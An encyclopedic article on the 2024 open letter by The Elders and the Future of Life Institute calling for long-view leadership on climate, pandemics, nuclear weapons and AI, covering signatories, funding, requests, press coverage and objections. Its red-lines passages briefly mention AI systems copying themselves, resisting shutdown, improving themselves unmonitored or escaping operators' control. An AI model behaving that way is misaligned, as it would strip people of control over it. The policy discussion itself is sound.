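# The 2024 open letter on long-view leadership from The Elders and the Future of Life Institute

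## Who wrote and signed the letter

On 15 February 2024, The Elders and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter to the world's political leaders. The Elders is a group of former leaders and human rights advocates, and FLI is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from powerful technology. They described the climate crisis, pandemics, nuclear weapons and ungoverned AI as existential threats. They asked leaders to address all four with "long-view leadership", which means looking past election cycles, basing decisions on evidence and serving future as well as present people.

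"Ungoverned AI" here means AI that companies develop without adequate public rules or oversight. Scholars usually reserve "existential threat" for a danger of human extinction, or of a collapse from which civilisation would never recover. The Future of Life Institute's *Open letter calling on world leaders to show long-view leadership* uses the term more loosely and never defines it. The signatories write that only "some" of the threats endanger life on earth itself, and they cite a pandemic that killed millions but did not come close to ending civilisation. They also acknowledge that nobody yet knows how significant the risks of AI will be.

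It also matters whether an agreement between states is binding. A binding agreement, such as a treaty, creates legal duties for the states that join it, while a declaration or voluntary pledge does not, whatever its political weight. The AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 produced only voluntary agreements. Sixteen technology companies announced safety commitments beforehand, and 27 states and the European Union signed a declaration at the end. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026), the institute's policy director, Mark Brakel, objected at the time that goodwill was not sufficient. The open letter calls for a pandemic treaty, which would bind its members, but for AI it calls only for "global governance", which could be binding or voluntary. The Elders have called for binding AI rules in separate statements.

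### The two organisations

Nelson Mandela founded The Elders in 2007 as a group that could "speak freely and boldly", in public and behind the scenes. Most of its members once ran a country or a large international body. They serve as unpaid trustees of a London charity with about twenty staff, and much of their work is meeting privately with people who still hold power. *Long-view leadership for long-term threats* (2025), the group's annual review for 2024, reports meetings with eleven heads of state or government that year. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, chaired the group when the letter came out. Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia, succeeded her that November.

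The president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) is Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT. FLI's staff lobby governments, fund research and run public campaigns, above all on AI. The institute was already known for the "pause letter" of March 2023, which asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its Futures program, which studies what good outcomes from new technology might look like, took on the partnership with The Elders. FLI's February 2024 newsletter, *FLI x The Elders, and #BanDeepfakes*, presented the letter to more than 42,000 subscribers as the partners' "first joint initiative".

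The letter names both organisations but no individual drafter, so who did what has to be inferred. The Elders' strategy for 2023 to 2027 already had programmes on three of the letter's four threats (climate, pandemics and nuclear weapons), plus one on conflict. AI, the fourth threat, has no programme of its own there and is FLI's main subject. But FLI may not have put AI on The Elders' agenda, because the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which helped pay for the strategy, describes it as already treating AI as both a potential threat and a potential solution. FLI also had money and a website built for collecting signatures, while The Elders had access to governments and a reputation that reached well beyond people who worry about AI.

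### Launch and campaign

The partners released the letter on the eve of the Munich Security Conference, a yearly meeting of ministers, military leaders and diplomats. Duncan (2024) reported in *Former world leaders call for 'long-view leadership' on threats to humanity* that the signatories urged attendees to confront the four threats, with the UN's Summit of the Future due in September. Wolfgang Ischinger, president of the conference's foundation, signed the letter.

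The Elders' discussions in Munich after the letter only partly matched its themes. Ban Ki-moon, the former UN secretary-general and a deputy chair of The Elders, wrote the following month in *We need to see an urgent change of direction in global decision-making* that the wars in Ukraine and Gaza had been the delegation's "central priority". The delegation also raised nuclear arms control and the pandemic accord. Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway, pressed her country's foreign minister to treat the accord as a foreign policy priority and not just a matter for the health ministry. Ban does not mention AI in his account of the meetings.

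For the launch, Tegmark offered two precedents, the ban on biological weapons and the rescue of the ozone layer, both of which rest on binding treaties. The Elders' *What is long-view leadership and why are Elders calling for it?* reproduces both examples.

The letter appeared in English, Spanish, French, German, Portuguese, Arabic and Chinese, but not in Russian, although Russian is an official language of the UN and the language of the state with the largest nuclear arsenal. Anyone could sign through a form on FLI's website, and the letter invited people of every generation and political view to do so. In March, Robinson and Tegmark followed up with a joint article in *Le Monde*.

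In the campaign's second push, just before the Summit of the Future, the partners launched four short films on 4 September 2024, one on each threat. Robinson and Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein, a former UN human rights chief, introduced the experts. Brianna Fruean, a climate activist from Samoa, spoke on climate; Olamide Samuel of the European Leadership Network on nuclear weapons; and Raj Panjabi, a former White House health official, on pandemics. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Kate Kallot, who runs an AI start-up working on African environmental data, spoke on AI.

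The films run from two and a half minutes to a little over three and were clearly made for sharing. The Elders' *Long-view leadership* (2024), a pack for partner organisations, supplied cuts of 15 to 22 seconds in landscape and portrait, ready-written posts, a hashtag and a calendar leading up to the summit. The campaign's web page, also titled *Long-view leadership*, shows the films next to a link for signing the letter.

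On 20 September, two days before the summit opened, about 200 guests attended a morning of discussions in New York. The speakers listed in The Elders' *Are we ready to lead together?* (2024) include Tegmark, FLI co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal. The event ended with a joint declaration, The Elders' *Intergenerational Call to Action* (2024), by all twelve active Elders and eight other people, mostly young experts and activists. One of the eight, Emilia Javorsky, directs FLI's Futures program.

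The declaration relies on a poll of about 10,000 people that The Elders had commissioned. In the poll, 76% called climate change the greatest threat, 71% saw pandemics as a significant threat and 60% saw AI as a possible threat to jobs, security or truth. The declaration attributes the AI figure to people "around the globe", but the poll covered five countries: the United States, South Africa, Brazil, India and Indonesia.

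### The signatories

The Elders (2024) published the letter with a selection of 50 signatories, including 13 Elders and 37 others. All 11 active members of the group signed, as did two emeritus members, Fernando Henrique Cardoso of Brazil and Lakhdar Brahimi of Algeria.

Former politicians and diplomats are prominent among the fifty signatories. Eleven had led a country, and eight of those are Elders. The other three are Gordon Brown of the United Kingdom, Julia Gillard of Australia and Oscar Arias of Costa Rica. No signatory was a serving president, prime minister or minister, because the letter addresses people in power and its sponsors are mostly people who no longer hold it. Eight signatories hold the Nobel Peace Prize, including Santos, the Iranian lawyer Shirin Ebadi and Mohamed ElBaradei, who once ran the International Atomic Energy Agency.

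More of the signatories work on climate than on any of the other three threats. They include Christiana Figueres, who formerly led the UN's climate negotiations, and activists such as Vanessa Nakate of Uganda, Luisa Neubauer of Germany and Mitzi Jonelle Tan of the Philippines. Business signatories include Richard Branson, the former Unilever chief executive Paul Polman and Strive Masiyiwa, the Zimbabwean founder of the Econet group. The few AI researchers who signed include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

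The signatories have somewhat closer ties to the two organizations than their job titles suggest. Tegmark, Javorsky and Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, appear under their FLI titles, but Tallinn appears only as a co-founder of Skype. Branson and the musician Peter Gabriel are patrons of The Elders and sit on their advisory council, which the list does not mention. Denis Mukwege, a Congolese surgeon, joined The Elders six weeks after signing, and Muhammad Yunus, the Bangladeshi founder of Grameen Bank, became an emeritus member in October. Without those eight and the Elders themselves, 29 of the fifty signatories remain. That is still a broad group, and people who already work together are the natural first signatories of any open letter, but the list is weaker evidence of independent agreement than its length implies.

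The fifty signatories in the selection come from about 35 countries. Eleven are from African states, and the United Kingdom has the largest contingent, with eight. Nobody comes from India, China or Russia, though neither nuclear arms control nor global AI rules would get far without China and Russia. The four Americans are two FLI officers, the investor Nicolas Berggruen and Charles Oppenheimer, a grandson of the physicist who led the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos; none is a politician. No signatory in the selection heads any of the six companies that FLI graded in its 2024 AI Safety Index: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind, xAI and China's Zhipu AI.

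The Elders' selection of fifty signatories includes no Chinese or Russian names and no AI executives. The full list on FLI's website could include some. But The Elders picked these fifty to impress, and a retired Chinese minister or the head of an AI lab would have been an obvious choice.

### How many people signed

The two organisations have given several totals for the number of signatories. The lowest is in what appears to be the launch press release, published on Look to the Stars, a website about celebrity charity work. The highest is on The Elders' online timeline for 2024.

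| Figure | Date | Whom it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| over 100 | at launch | first signatories | Look to the Stars |
| more than 130 | 15 February 2024 | first signatories | Duncan |
| over 150 | March 2024 | first signatories | Ban |
| over 150, from nearly 60 countries | after the launch | first signatories | The Elders, campaign page |
| more than 2,500 | end of February 2024 | everyone | Future of Life Institute, newsletter |
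| nearly 4,000 | April 2025 | everyone | The Elders, annual review |
| nearly 4,000 | May 2026 | everyone | Future of Life Institute, annual report |
| over 4,000 | undated | everyone | The Elders, timeline |
| 2,672 | September 2026 | everyone | Future of Life Institute, counter on the letter's page |

Most of the variation in the reported number of signatories comes from whether members of the public are counted. The figures in the thousands include them. The figures between 100 and 150 cover only the prominent people whom the organisers presented as the letter's first backers, and that number probably rose as late replies came in. The Elders' annual review uses "global leaders, experts and public figures" for the 150 on one page and for the nearly 4,000 on another, but the phrase is accurate only for the 150.

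The gap between 2,672 and 4,000 is harder to explain, because both are given as the total number of signatories. The letter had passed 2,500 signatures within two weeks. Over the next two and a half years, fewer than 200 more people signed if FLI's counter is right, or well over a thousand if the annual reports are. FLI may have removed duplicate or false names, since it invites people to report signatures added in error, or The Elders may have collected some names separately. Neither organisation explains the difference, and FLI has used both numbers. The counter's figure of 2,672 is the more cautious one to cite.

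### Who paid

FLI co-wrote the letter and also funded the campaign. FLI's *The Elders* (2025), an entry in its grant records, lists $294,160 to support the Long-View Leadership project, and its *2024 Grants* includes the grant among that year's awards. Neither entry has a start date or a budget, so the money may have covered the letter, the films, the New York event or some combination of them. The money seems to have gone through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, since Grantable's *Future of Life Institute*, a summary of FLI's US tax filings, lists The Elders as one of several projects behind a $2.47 million grant to that foundation.

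Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Leadership on Existential Threats* records $258,871 for a project running from 12 March 2024 to 11 March 2025, and its description dates the open letter to before the project began. The grant therefore paid for later work, including events in May and September, communications and the joint declaration. The May event, held in São Paulo, was about climate. A third funder contributed earlier. Packard Foundation's *The Elders Foundation* lists $150,000 in 2023 towards a campaign and a 2024 symposium on existential threats.

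The Elders' accounts put the cost of the effort, a one-year "Existential Threats" project, at £1.096 million in 2024, more than they spent on any of their four standing programmes. Grants tied to the project covered £554,000 of that, and general funds covered the rest. The three grants come to about £550,000 at the exchange rates of the time, which is close to that figure, but the accounts do not name the grants and the Templeton project continued into 2025. On those figures, FLI paid roughly a fifth of the total. The Elders planned to move some of the project's work in 2025 into their standing programmes, none of which is about AI.

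## What the letter asks for

Most of the open letter's roughly 550 words are about how leaders should behave. Its four policy requests are all in one sentence near the end.

### The argument

In the text hosted by the Future of Life Institute, the signatories say that the four threats endanger everyone. They say some of the harm has already arrived, through a changing climate, a pandemic that cost trillions, and wars in which people have openly raised the use of nuclear weapons. They believe the knowledge and resources to deal with these problems exist, but that too many leaders lack "the political will or capability" to use them and settle for short-term fixes. They argue that leaders have to cooperate because no country can handle the biggest risks alone, and they are confident that cooperation would work for all four threats. They address candidates as well as incumbents because half the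 world's adults faced elections in 2024.

The letter claims that the knowledge needed to address these threats already exists. If that is false, more determined leaders would not be enough. The claim is easy to accept for climate change and nuclear weapons, since engineers know how to build wind farms and governments have negotiated arms cuts before. It is harder to accept for AI, because the signatories themselves admit that the size of the risk is unknown. The key messages of the campaign's later film on AI, given in The Elders' *Long-View Leadership Digital Partner Pack* (2024), include a warning that developers are heading towards systems that exceed human capabilities, with "no guarantees" about the goals those systems might have. If that is right, some of the scientific knowledge needed for AI is still missing. Determined leaders could fund the research, or hold companies back until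 someone has done it, but the research would still have to succeed.

### The five principles

Besides a longer horizon and respect for evidence, the signatories expect long-view leaders to resolve hard problems instead of just managing them, and to listen to the people affected. They break the idea down into five principles. Leaders should:

1. look beyond the next election and serve both present and future generations;
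2. accept that lasting answers take compromise and collaboration;
3. show compassion for all people, and make policy that respects their equal dignity and rights;
4. uphold international law, and accept that durable agreements need transparency and accountability;
5. offer hope for a shared future and not play on past divisions.

The first principle responds to a problem of timing. A government that funds outbreak detection pays now, but the benefit may go to its successors or to another country. In a comment The Elders published with the principles, Robinson added that long-view leadership does not mean neglecting present problems, and that the same decisions should help "people struggling now".

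The fourth principle comes closest to a mechanism, because a state that accepts it has to let others see whether it is keeping its commitments. It was also the principle The Elders were most worried about in spring 2024. After their May board meeting in São Paulo, they warned that failures of political leadership had put the foundations of international law at serious risk of collapse.

The rest is general enough that few politicians would disagree with it. The signatories say that long-view leaders must often act against "vested interests", but they do not name any, such as oil producers, arms makers or AI companies. They also do not propose an institution, such as Wales's commissioner for future generations, to push leaders who lack these virtues to act the same way.

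### Tegmark's case for acting early

Newsio's *Richard Branson and Oppenheimer’s grandson urge action* reproduces a CNBC interview in which Tegmark gave a reason, beyond a preference for the long term, why governments should act quickly on a risk of unknown size. He said people have usually made new technology safe by learning from mistakes. They invented fire and later the fire extinguisher, and the car and later the seatbelt, traffic lights and speed limits. This works as long as society survives each mistake and can correct it. Once a technology is powerful enough, a single mistake could be catastrophic, and there may be no chance to apply the lesson.

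Tegmark's alternative was "safety engineering", working out what could go wrong before it does. He gave the example of the moon programme, whose engineers thought through the dangers of putting people on top of explosive fuel tanks and sending them beyond the reach of help. He denied that this was "doomerism" and said nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and increasingly powerful AI need the same treatment.

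The moon programme is an imperfect example because its engineers also learned from a mistake. NASA redesigned the Apollo capsule after a fire during a launch rehearsal killed three astronauts in 1967. But the programme could recover from that loss, and Tegmark's point is about losses from which nobody could recover. The argument also applies to some of the letter's threats better than others. Climate change, which Tegmark left off his list, builds up over decades and leaves time for correction, at least until some change becomes irreversible.

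Applied to AI, his reasoning means that uncertainty about the size of the risk is a reason to act before the evidence is complete, and that somebody has to show in advance that a system is safe. The letter does not state either point explicitly.

### The four requests

The letter's sentence of requests begins with "Governments can get to work now". The table sets out how far each request goes beyond that.

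| Request | Who must act | Through what instrument | By when | How others would check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance for clean energy | Governments | An agreement on how to pay for the transition, with no forum or sum | "Now" | Not stated |
| Nuclear arms control | Governments, with no mention of particular nuclear powers | Renewed talks, with no particular treaty as the goal | "Now" | Not stated |
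| Pandemics | Governments | An equitable pandemic treaty | "Now" | Not stated |
| AI | Governments | "Global governance", with no treaty, agency or standard | A start "now" | Not stated |

None of the four requests has a deadline or a method of checking. The signatories describe the Summit of the Future as a moment "to change direction", but they do not list what leaders should agree there. That is normal for an open letter, and three of the requests could draw on current or past negotiations. Members of the World Health Organization were already drafting a pandemic agreement, which they aimed to finish by May 2024. Governments were due to settle a new climate finance goal that November. The United States and Russia had a long history of arms control, although Russia had suspended its part in their last major nuclear treaty a year earlier.

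The AI request is the least specific of the four. The signatories ask governments to "conclude" a pandemic treaty and "relaunch" arms talks, but only to "start to build" governance for AI. They say this governance should make AI "a force for good, not a runaway risk", but not what it would consist of. A government could claim to have met the request either by sending a minister to a conference or by signing a treaty that lets inspectors into data centres. There was no worldwide negotiation on AI for the signatories to cite. The Council of Europe was finishing a treaty on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in September 2024, but they do not mention it.

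The Elders and the Future of Life Institute may have meant to fill in the details later. When The Elders released the letter, they promised to spend the following months pressing for "bold, practical solutions". The four films of September 2024 were the main attempt to provide some.

The films' key messages on nuclear weapons name two treaties that the letter does not. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and commits its members to negotiate on disarmament. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017, bans them, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The climate messages ask leaders to carry out their existing commitments and call fossil fuels the "elephant in the room". The pandemic messages do not mention the pandemic treaty, but ask presidents and prime ministers to take charge of preparedness themselves and to invest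 billions over several years in faster vaccines, outbreak detection and clinical trials.

### The Elders' more specific positions on AI

Both organisations already had detailed ideas about AI when they wrote the letter. In May 2023, Future of Life Institute's *FLI on “A Statement on AI Risk” and Next Steps* (2023) had recommended measures similar to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. The Elders had released their own proposal after a board meeting in Seoul, as The Korea Times (2023) reported.

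The Elders asked any willing country, or group of countries, to request that the UN General Assembly have the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, draft a treaty creating an international AI safety agency. Their models were the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to make them. They said no existing agency had the mandate and expertise for the job. They also rejected industry self-regulation and the permissive approach that governments had taken to the early internet.

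The 2023 proposal therefore has most of what the letter's AI request lacks: someone to take the first step, a procedure, a binding instrument and, by analogy with the IAEA, a way of checking. It sets no date, and the commission often takes years to produce a draft. Ten of the eleven active Elders who signed the letter had signed the proposal less than nine months earlier; the exception was Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand. They were more certain about the danger in 2023, when they wrote that AI's rate of progress, without proper global regulation, "poses an existential threat to humanity". In the letter they said that the size of the risk was not yet known.

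The Elders continued to support the proposal after the letter. In a statement published by The Elders after the Seoul summit of May 2024, Robinson wrote that AI safety could not depend on voluntary agreements between companies and a few states. She asked for "binding, globally agreed regulations" and repeated the call for an international safety body. She welcomed the EU's AI Act and a California bill on the safety of large models, which the state's governor later vetoed, but thought governments lacked the expertise to keep up. In October, The Elders (2024) called for "meaningful and enforceable regulation".

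Robinson demands binding rules, but people who signed the letter agreed only to its more general request. The two are easy to confuse because her statement also uses the letter's phrase "a force for good, not a runaway risk" and ends with an invitation to sign the letter. The Elders evidently saw binding rules as the way to deliver what the letter asks for.

#### Red lines

The September 2024 film on AI introduced a different kind of rule. According to its key messages, legislators should set "red lines" and make developers prove that their systems do not cross them. The two examples are that an AI system should not copy itself or advise terrorists on building weapons. The World Economic Forum (2025) describes red lines in much the same way, as specific limits on what AI systems may do, and adds breaking into computer systems as an example. It presents them as a starting point, not a complete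 list of bad behaviour.

Most importantly, the film's proposal would require developers to prove that a system is safe in certain respects before selling it. Under many safety laws, by contrast, a company may sell a product until a regulator shows that it is dangerous. The proposal would make Tegmark's safety engineering a legal duty, which could be very strict. If nobody can guarantee what goals an advanced system has, as the film's messages warn, a developer may be unable to prove that the system will never copy itself, and the rule would keep it off the market. The pack does not cover how much proof would be enough.

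Robinson and Santos returned to the subject of red lines in September 2025, when both signed an international appeal organised by three research and policy groups. According to the launch announcement, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), more than 200 prominent people had signed. They urged governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026, whereas the 2024 letter set no deadline for its AI request.

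The Global Call for AI Red Lines explains how enforcement could work. A treaty would set common rules so that companies could not move to laxer countries. National regulators would license advanced systems, require safety audits and punish violations, and an independent technical body modelled on the IAEA would verify compliance. The campaign does not endorse any particular red line, leaving that choice to scientists and diplomats. Its examples include bans on handing nuclear launch decisions to AI and on systems that people could not shut down after losing control of them.

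The appeal asks for working red lines by the end of 2026, but this deadline is less firm than it appears. Under the organisers' suggested route, governments would only open talks on a binding treaty by then, through a UN resolution or a joint statement by ministers.

The later, more demanding appeal on AI drew support from several groups missing from The Elders' selection of fifty names, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's head of information security, several prominent Chinese academics and Z.ai, the Chinese developer formerly known as Zhipu AI. The comparison is not quite fair, because the later appeal covers one subject instead of four and leaves the choice of red lines open, and concern about AI had grown in the meantime. Still, it suggests that the 2024 letter did not need a vague AI request to attract a broad coalition and could have asked for more.

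#### The 2026 positions

By 2026 The Elders were treating AI as a separate area of work. They issued several texts on it in one year, including *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*, a joint appeal with AI researchers. Zedillo (2023), a former president of Mexico and member of the group, had written only that they would follow AI and respond to it through their existing programmes.

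In July 2026 Santos and Mukwege signed a declaration at a meeting of Nobel laureates at the Vatican. The text, in The Elders' *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), connects AI and nuclear weapons, which the letter lists as separate threats. The laureates ask for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems, so that people keep meaningful control. They also say that no organisation should let AI systems improve themselves fully automatically unless someone can monitor and stop the process. They want governments and companies to set up shared checks that would make a coordinated slowdown of advanced AI possible. They go well beyond the letter's request for nuclear talks, asking nuclear states to lower alert levels, give leaders more time to decide, and negotiate the elimination of their arsenals within a fixed period.

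Like the letter's five principles, the AI Principles that The Elders published on 21 September 2026 describe how a leader should behave, but they are more specific. Under them, leaders should not depend on the AI industry for advice, infrastructure or campaign support while they regulate it, and a voter or journalist could check whether they do. Leaders should also reject weapons that choose their own targets, and tell the public what nobody, "including its makers", yet knows about AI's risks.

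The Principles also name the countries that should go first, which neither the letter nor the 2023 proposal did. Under the Principles, the United States and China "must take the lead in initiating the negotiation" of common safety standards. Roytburg (2026), *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the two governments held talks on AI that same week.

The Principles and the Vatican declaration do not fit together easily on the pace of development. The Elders write that the aim of international cooperation "is not to slow progress", but two months earlier their chair had signed the declaration, which calls for the means to slow it. The positions are compatible if slowing down is only an emergency option, but The Elders do not say that.

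The Elders have also become less definite about the institution they want. *Artificial Intelligence*, their page on this work, lists a "global norm-setting body" among its priorities, and the only binding international agreement it mentions is one on autonomous weapons. A norm-setting body would write standards, while the agency The Elders proposed in 2023 would also have carried out inspections if it followed the IAEA model.

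## Reception and objections

The Elders list *Le Monde*, Bloomberg TV, the BBC World Service, Spain's *El Mundo* and the UK's Press Association newswire among the outlets that covered the open letter. Technology and business sites also ran the story within a day or two, but gave their readers quite different ideas of what the letter was about.

### Press coverage

Many technology and business writers led with AI and two famous names, Richard Branson and Oppenheimer. CNBC's headline, which Newsio reproduces, had Branson and "Oppenheimer's grandson" urging action "to stop AI and climate 'catastrophe'". Business Insider's *Richard Branson and Oppenheimer's grandson among those warning about future AI risks* (2024) mentions all four threats, but its headline omits climate. Charles Oppenheimer probably received more prominence than a former UN secretary-general because the film *Oppenheimer* had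 come out the previous summer.

Two headlines misstated the letter. Nunwick (2024), in *AI could pose ‘grave danger’ to the world, warns open letter*, applied to AI alone a phrase that the signatories use for all the threats together. She also reported them as saying that AI could make the climate crisis worse, which they do not say. *Oppenheimer’s Grandson Signs Letter Saying AI Threatens “Life on Earth”*, which the Lifeboat Foundation apparently reposted from the website Futurism, also singles out AI. The signatories say only that "some" of the threats endanger life on Earth, without specifying AI. Business Insider quoted the passage, so its readers could see what the letter said.

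Other technology sites were more careful. TechSpot named all four threats in its opening sentence and covered all four requests. Silicon UK's *Open Letter Urges Action To Address AI, And Other Global Risks* put AI first but reproduced the five principles and the requests almost in full.

General news coverage was closer to the letter's balance. Duncan, writing for *The National* in Abu Dhabi, opened with Gordon Brown and "rising threats to humanity" and gave AI no special prominence. Because the letter covers four threats, trade publications could focus on the ones closest to their field. The sustainability news site edie gave AI less emphasis. Its summary of the risks lists the climate and nature crises, pandemics, conflict and disinformation, although the letter does not mention disinformation. It also linked the letter to a World Economic Forum survey in which experts had just ranked false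 information as the worst risk of the next two years.

The press covered the letter widely, but reporters only summarised the text and quoted Tegmark or members of The Elders. They quoted no outside critics or serving officials. The Elders counted about 5,830 media mentions of the group in 2024, only 6% more than the year before, and that total includes their much-reported statements on Gaza.

### Signatures compared with FLI's other letters

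The long-view letter has one of the lower signature counts among FLI's open letters, according to the running counts FLI keeps.

| Letter | Launched | Main request | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research priorities for AI | 2015 | Research to make AI reliable and beneficial | 11,251 |
| Pause letter | March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | 31,810 |
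| Long-view leadership | February 2024 | Long-term, cooperative decisions on four threats | 2,672 |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Autumn 2025 | A ban on developing AI that far surpasses people, until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | 134,015 |

The pause letter has about twelve times as many signatures as the long-view letter, and the Statement on Superintelligence has fifty times as many. The Elders give a higher total for the long-view letter, nearly 4,000, but the pause letter has eight times that number.

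Older letters have had longer to collect signatures, but the Statement on Superintelligence, the newest, has more than the long-view letter. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, reported more than 50,000 signatures soon after the statement's launch, and the number has more than doubled since. According to FLI's figures, the long-view letter gained few signatures after its first two weeks.

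The campaigns also had different aims. The Statement on Superintelligence makes one blunt demand. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*, reported that an unusual mix of celebrities supported it and that the public generally agreed in polling. The Elders wanted to reach heads of government, who are more likely to notice Ban Ki-moon's name than another thousand signatures from the public. The subject may matter too. Future of Life Institute shows only 998 signatures for its letter against nuclear escalation, which suggests that the people who sign its letters are mostly interested in AI.

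### No known reply or direct criticism

The organisers shared the letter with governments around the world, according to Silicon UK, but no public reply has been found. The Elders and FLI do not mention one in their accounts of the campaign, though they would have had good reason to. Ban describes what The Elders told ministers in Munich but not what the ministers thought of the letter. Some governments may have replied in private, as The Elders do much of their work privately.

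Published criticism of this particular letter is just as hard to find, probably because little in it would provoke anyone. It does not ask any company to stop anything, unlike the pause letter, which made a demand concerning named companies' products and drew an objection from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

All four objections below therefore come from debates about other texts and proposals. Three were aimed mainly at a one-sentence statement, released by the Center for AI Safety in May 2023, that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Elders cited that statement in their 2023 proposal on AI, and Geoffrey Hinton signed both the statement and the long-view letter. But the two texts differ, and some of the objections apply less well to the letter.

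### AI beside better-established threats

Scientists can measure a warming climate and count the dead in a pandemic, but nobody has seen AI bring down a civilisation. The letter lists AI alongside climate change and pandemics, which may lead readers to find the threat from AI more credible because of decades of evidence about the other two.

Sasha Luccioni, climate lead at the AI company Hugging Face, made a version of this objection to the 2023 statement. She told Vice that putting AI "on the same level as climate change and pandemics" was misleading, because those already affected millions of people, while the destruction of humanity by AI was "very hypothetical". *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, objects to the comparison with nuclear war. It accepts that AI needs an urgent response, but warns that equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack could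 revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

The long-view letter is open to Luccioni's objection because it calls all four threats existential without defining the word. The headline about AI and "life on earth" is a small example of a strong claim about one threat being applied to another. In the letter's defence, it admits uncertainty about AI, and the 2023 statement has no comparable admission.

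The main reply is that governments have to prepare for some dangers before anyone can prove they are real. No two nuclear-armed states have ever fought a nuclear war, yet few people think arms control is premature. The environmentalist Bill McKibben had more reason than most to worry that AI would draw attention from climate change, but he signed the 2023 statement. He told Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one of these problems in time. If he is right, waiting for evidence on AI as good as the evidence on climate would repeat that mistake.

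Whether AI belongs on the list depends on evidence about AI. The most useful evidence would be tests and real incidents that show whether advanced systems can escape their operators' control or seriously help someone make a biological weapon. Luccioni was speaking in 2023, so her phrase "very hypothetical" needs to be checked against later events. A survey could settle the separate question of whether the list misleads people, by asking one group about AI alone and another about AI within the list, then comparing how likely each group thinks a catastrophe is.

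### Distraction from present harms

Lazar, Narayanan and Howard (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, wrote that a "global priority" should be among the most important and urgent problems humanity faces. By that standard, making extinction from AI a global priority needs a strong justification, because regulators have limited staff and legislators have limited time, so other problems would have to wait.

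In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the 2023 statement "self-serving hype" that drew public and regulatory attention away from biased algorithms, exploited workers, stolen data and the technology's energy use. The linguist Emily Bender made a similar complaint. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, replied that it would be reckless either to ignore present harms or to attend only to them.

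Baker's charge of self-interest does not fit the long-view letter well, since no AI executive is among the signatories The Elders chose to publish. The complaint about attention fits better, because the letter does not name any harm that AI is already causing. The signatories do ask leaders to deal with "both current concerns and long-term risks", and Robinson repeated the point at the launch.

The two organisations' actions are better evidence than their promises. In the newsletter that announced the letter, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) also launched a campaign for laws against nonconsensual deepfakes, with partners including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Women Against Violence Europe. It also offered grants of $15,000 for papers on how AI affects UN goals on poverty, health, energy and climate. FLI, at least, was working on both kinds of harm in the same month.

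The Elders moved much further towards the critics' position in their April 2026 call to action, *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*. Its sixteen signatories include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had both signed the pause letter, as well as scholars who study AI's effects on society, such as Kate Crawford, Alondra Nelson and Lucy Suchman. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences also signed.

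In the call to action, The Elders and their co-signatories say that AI safety "must be broadened to include its social, political, and economic impact". They ask for urgent action in three areas:

- **Peace and security:** they say armed forces are putting commercial AI into weapons too early and that such systems are already enabling violations of international law.
- **Rule of law and human rights:** they cite mass surveillance, discrimination and political disinformation.
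- **The environment:** they point to data centres that use more electricity than entire countries and draw on water in places short of it.

The letter shows that people from both sides of the argument can agree on a text, but it doesn't mention extinction or loss of control over AI. The closest it comes is a warning that biological, chemical and nuclear risks "could be catastrophic". It is at least as much a concession to the critics as a rebuttal.

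Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the 2023 article with Lazar and Howard, has since restated his position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), written with Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They think the most neglected defence is societal resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, and they urge governments to reform institutions.

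Resilience reduces the need to choose between addressing present and future harms. Better outbreak detection, for example, is useful whether a disease comes from nature or from someone who used AI to design it. The emphasis on institutions also challenges the long-view letter, which mostly asks for leaders with better qualities, because an institution can keep working under a leader who has none of them.

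Researchers could test the claim that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms by comparing records from before and after 2023, when extinction became a mainstream topic. These could include discrimination cases brought by regulators, grants for work on present harms, and the time parliaments spent on those harms. But attention to all aspects of AI was growing, so present harms could have received a smaller share of it and still more in total. Critics would need to show that work on present harms lost attention or resources it would otherwise have had.

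### Appeals that commit nobody

The long-view letter is vague enough that a president could endorse all of it and change nothing, and nobody could show that a promise had been broken. Meyer suspected that the 2023 statement appealed to AI executives such as Altman partly because it was also vague, which let them advertise the power of their technology without accepting any limit on what they did next. The long-view signatories had no such commercial motive, but most held no public office and so could not commit a government to anything.

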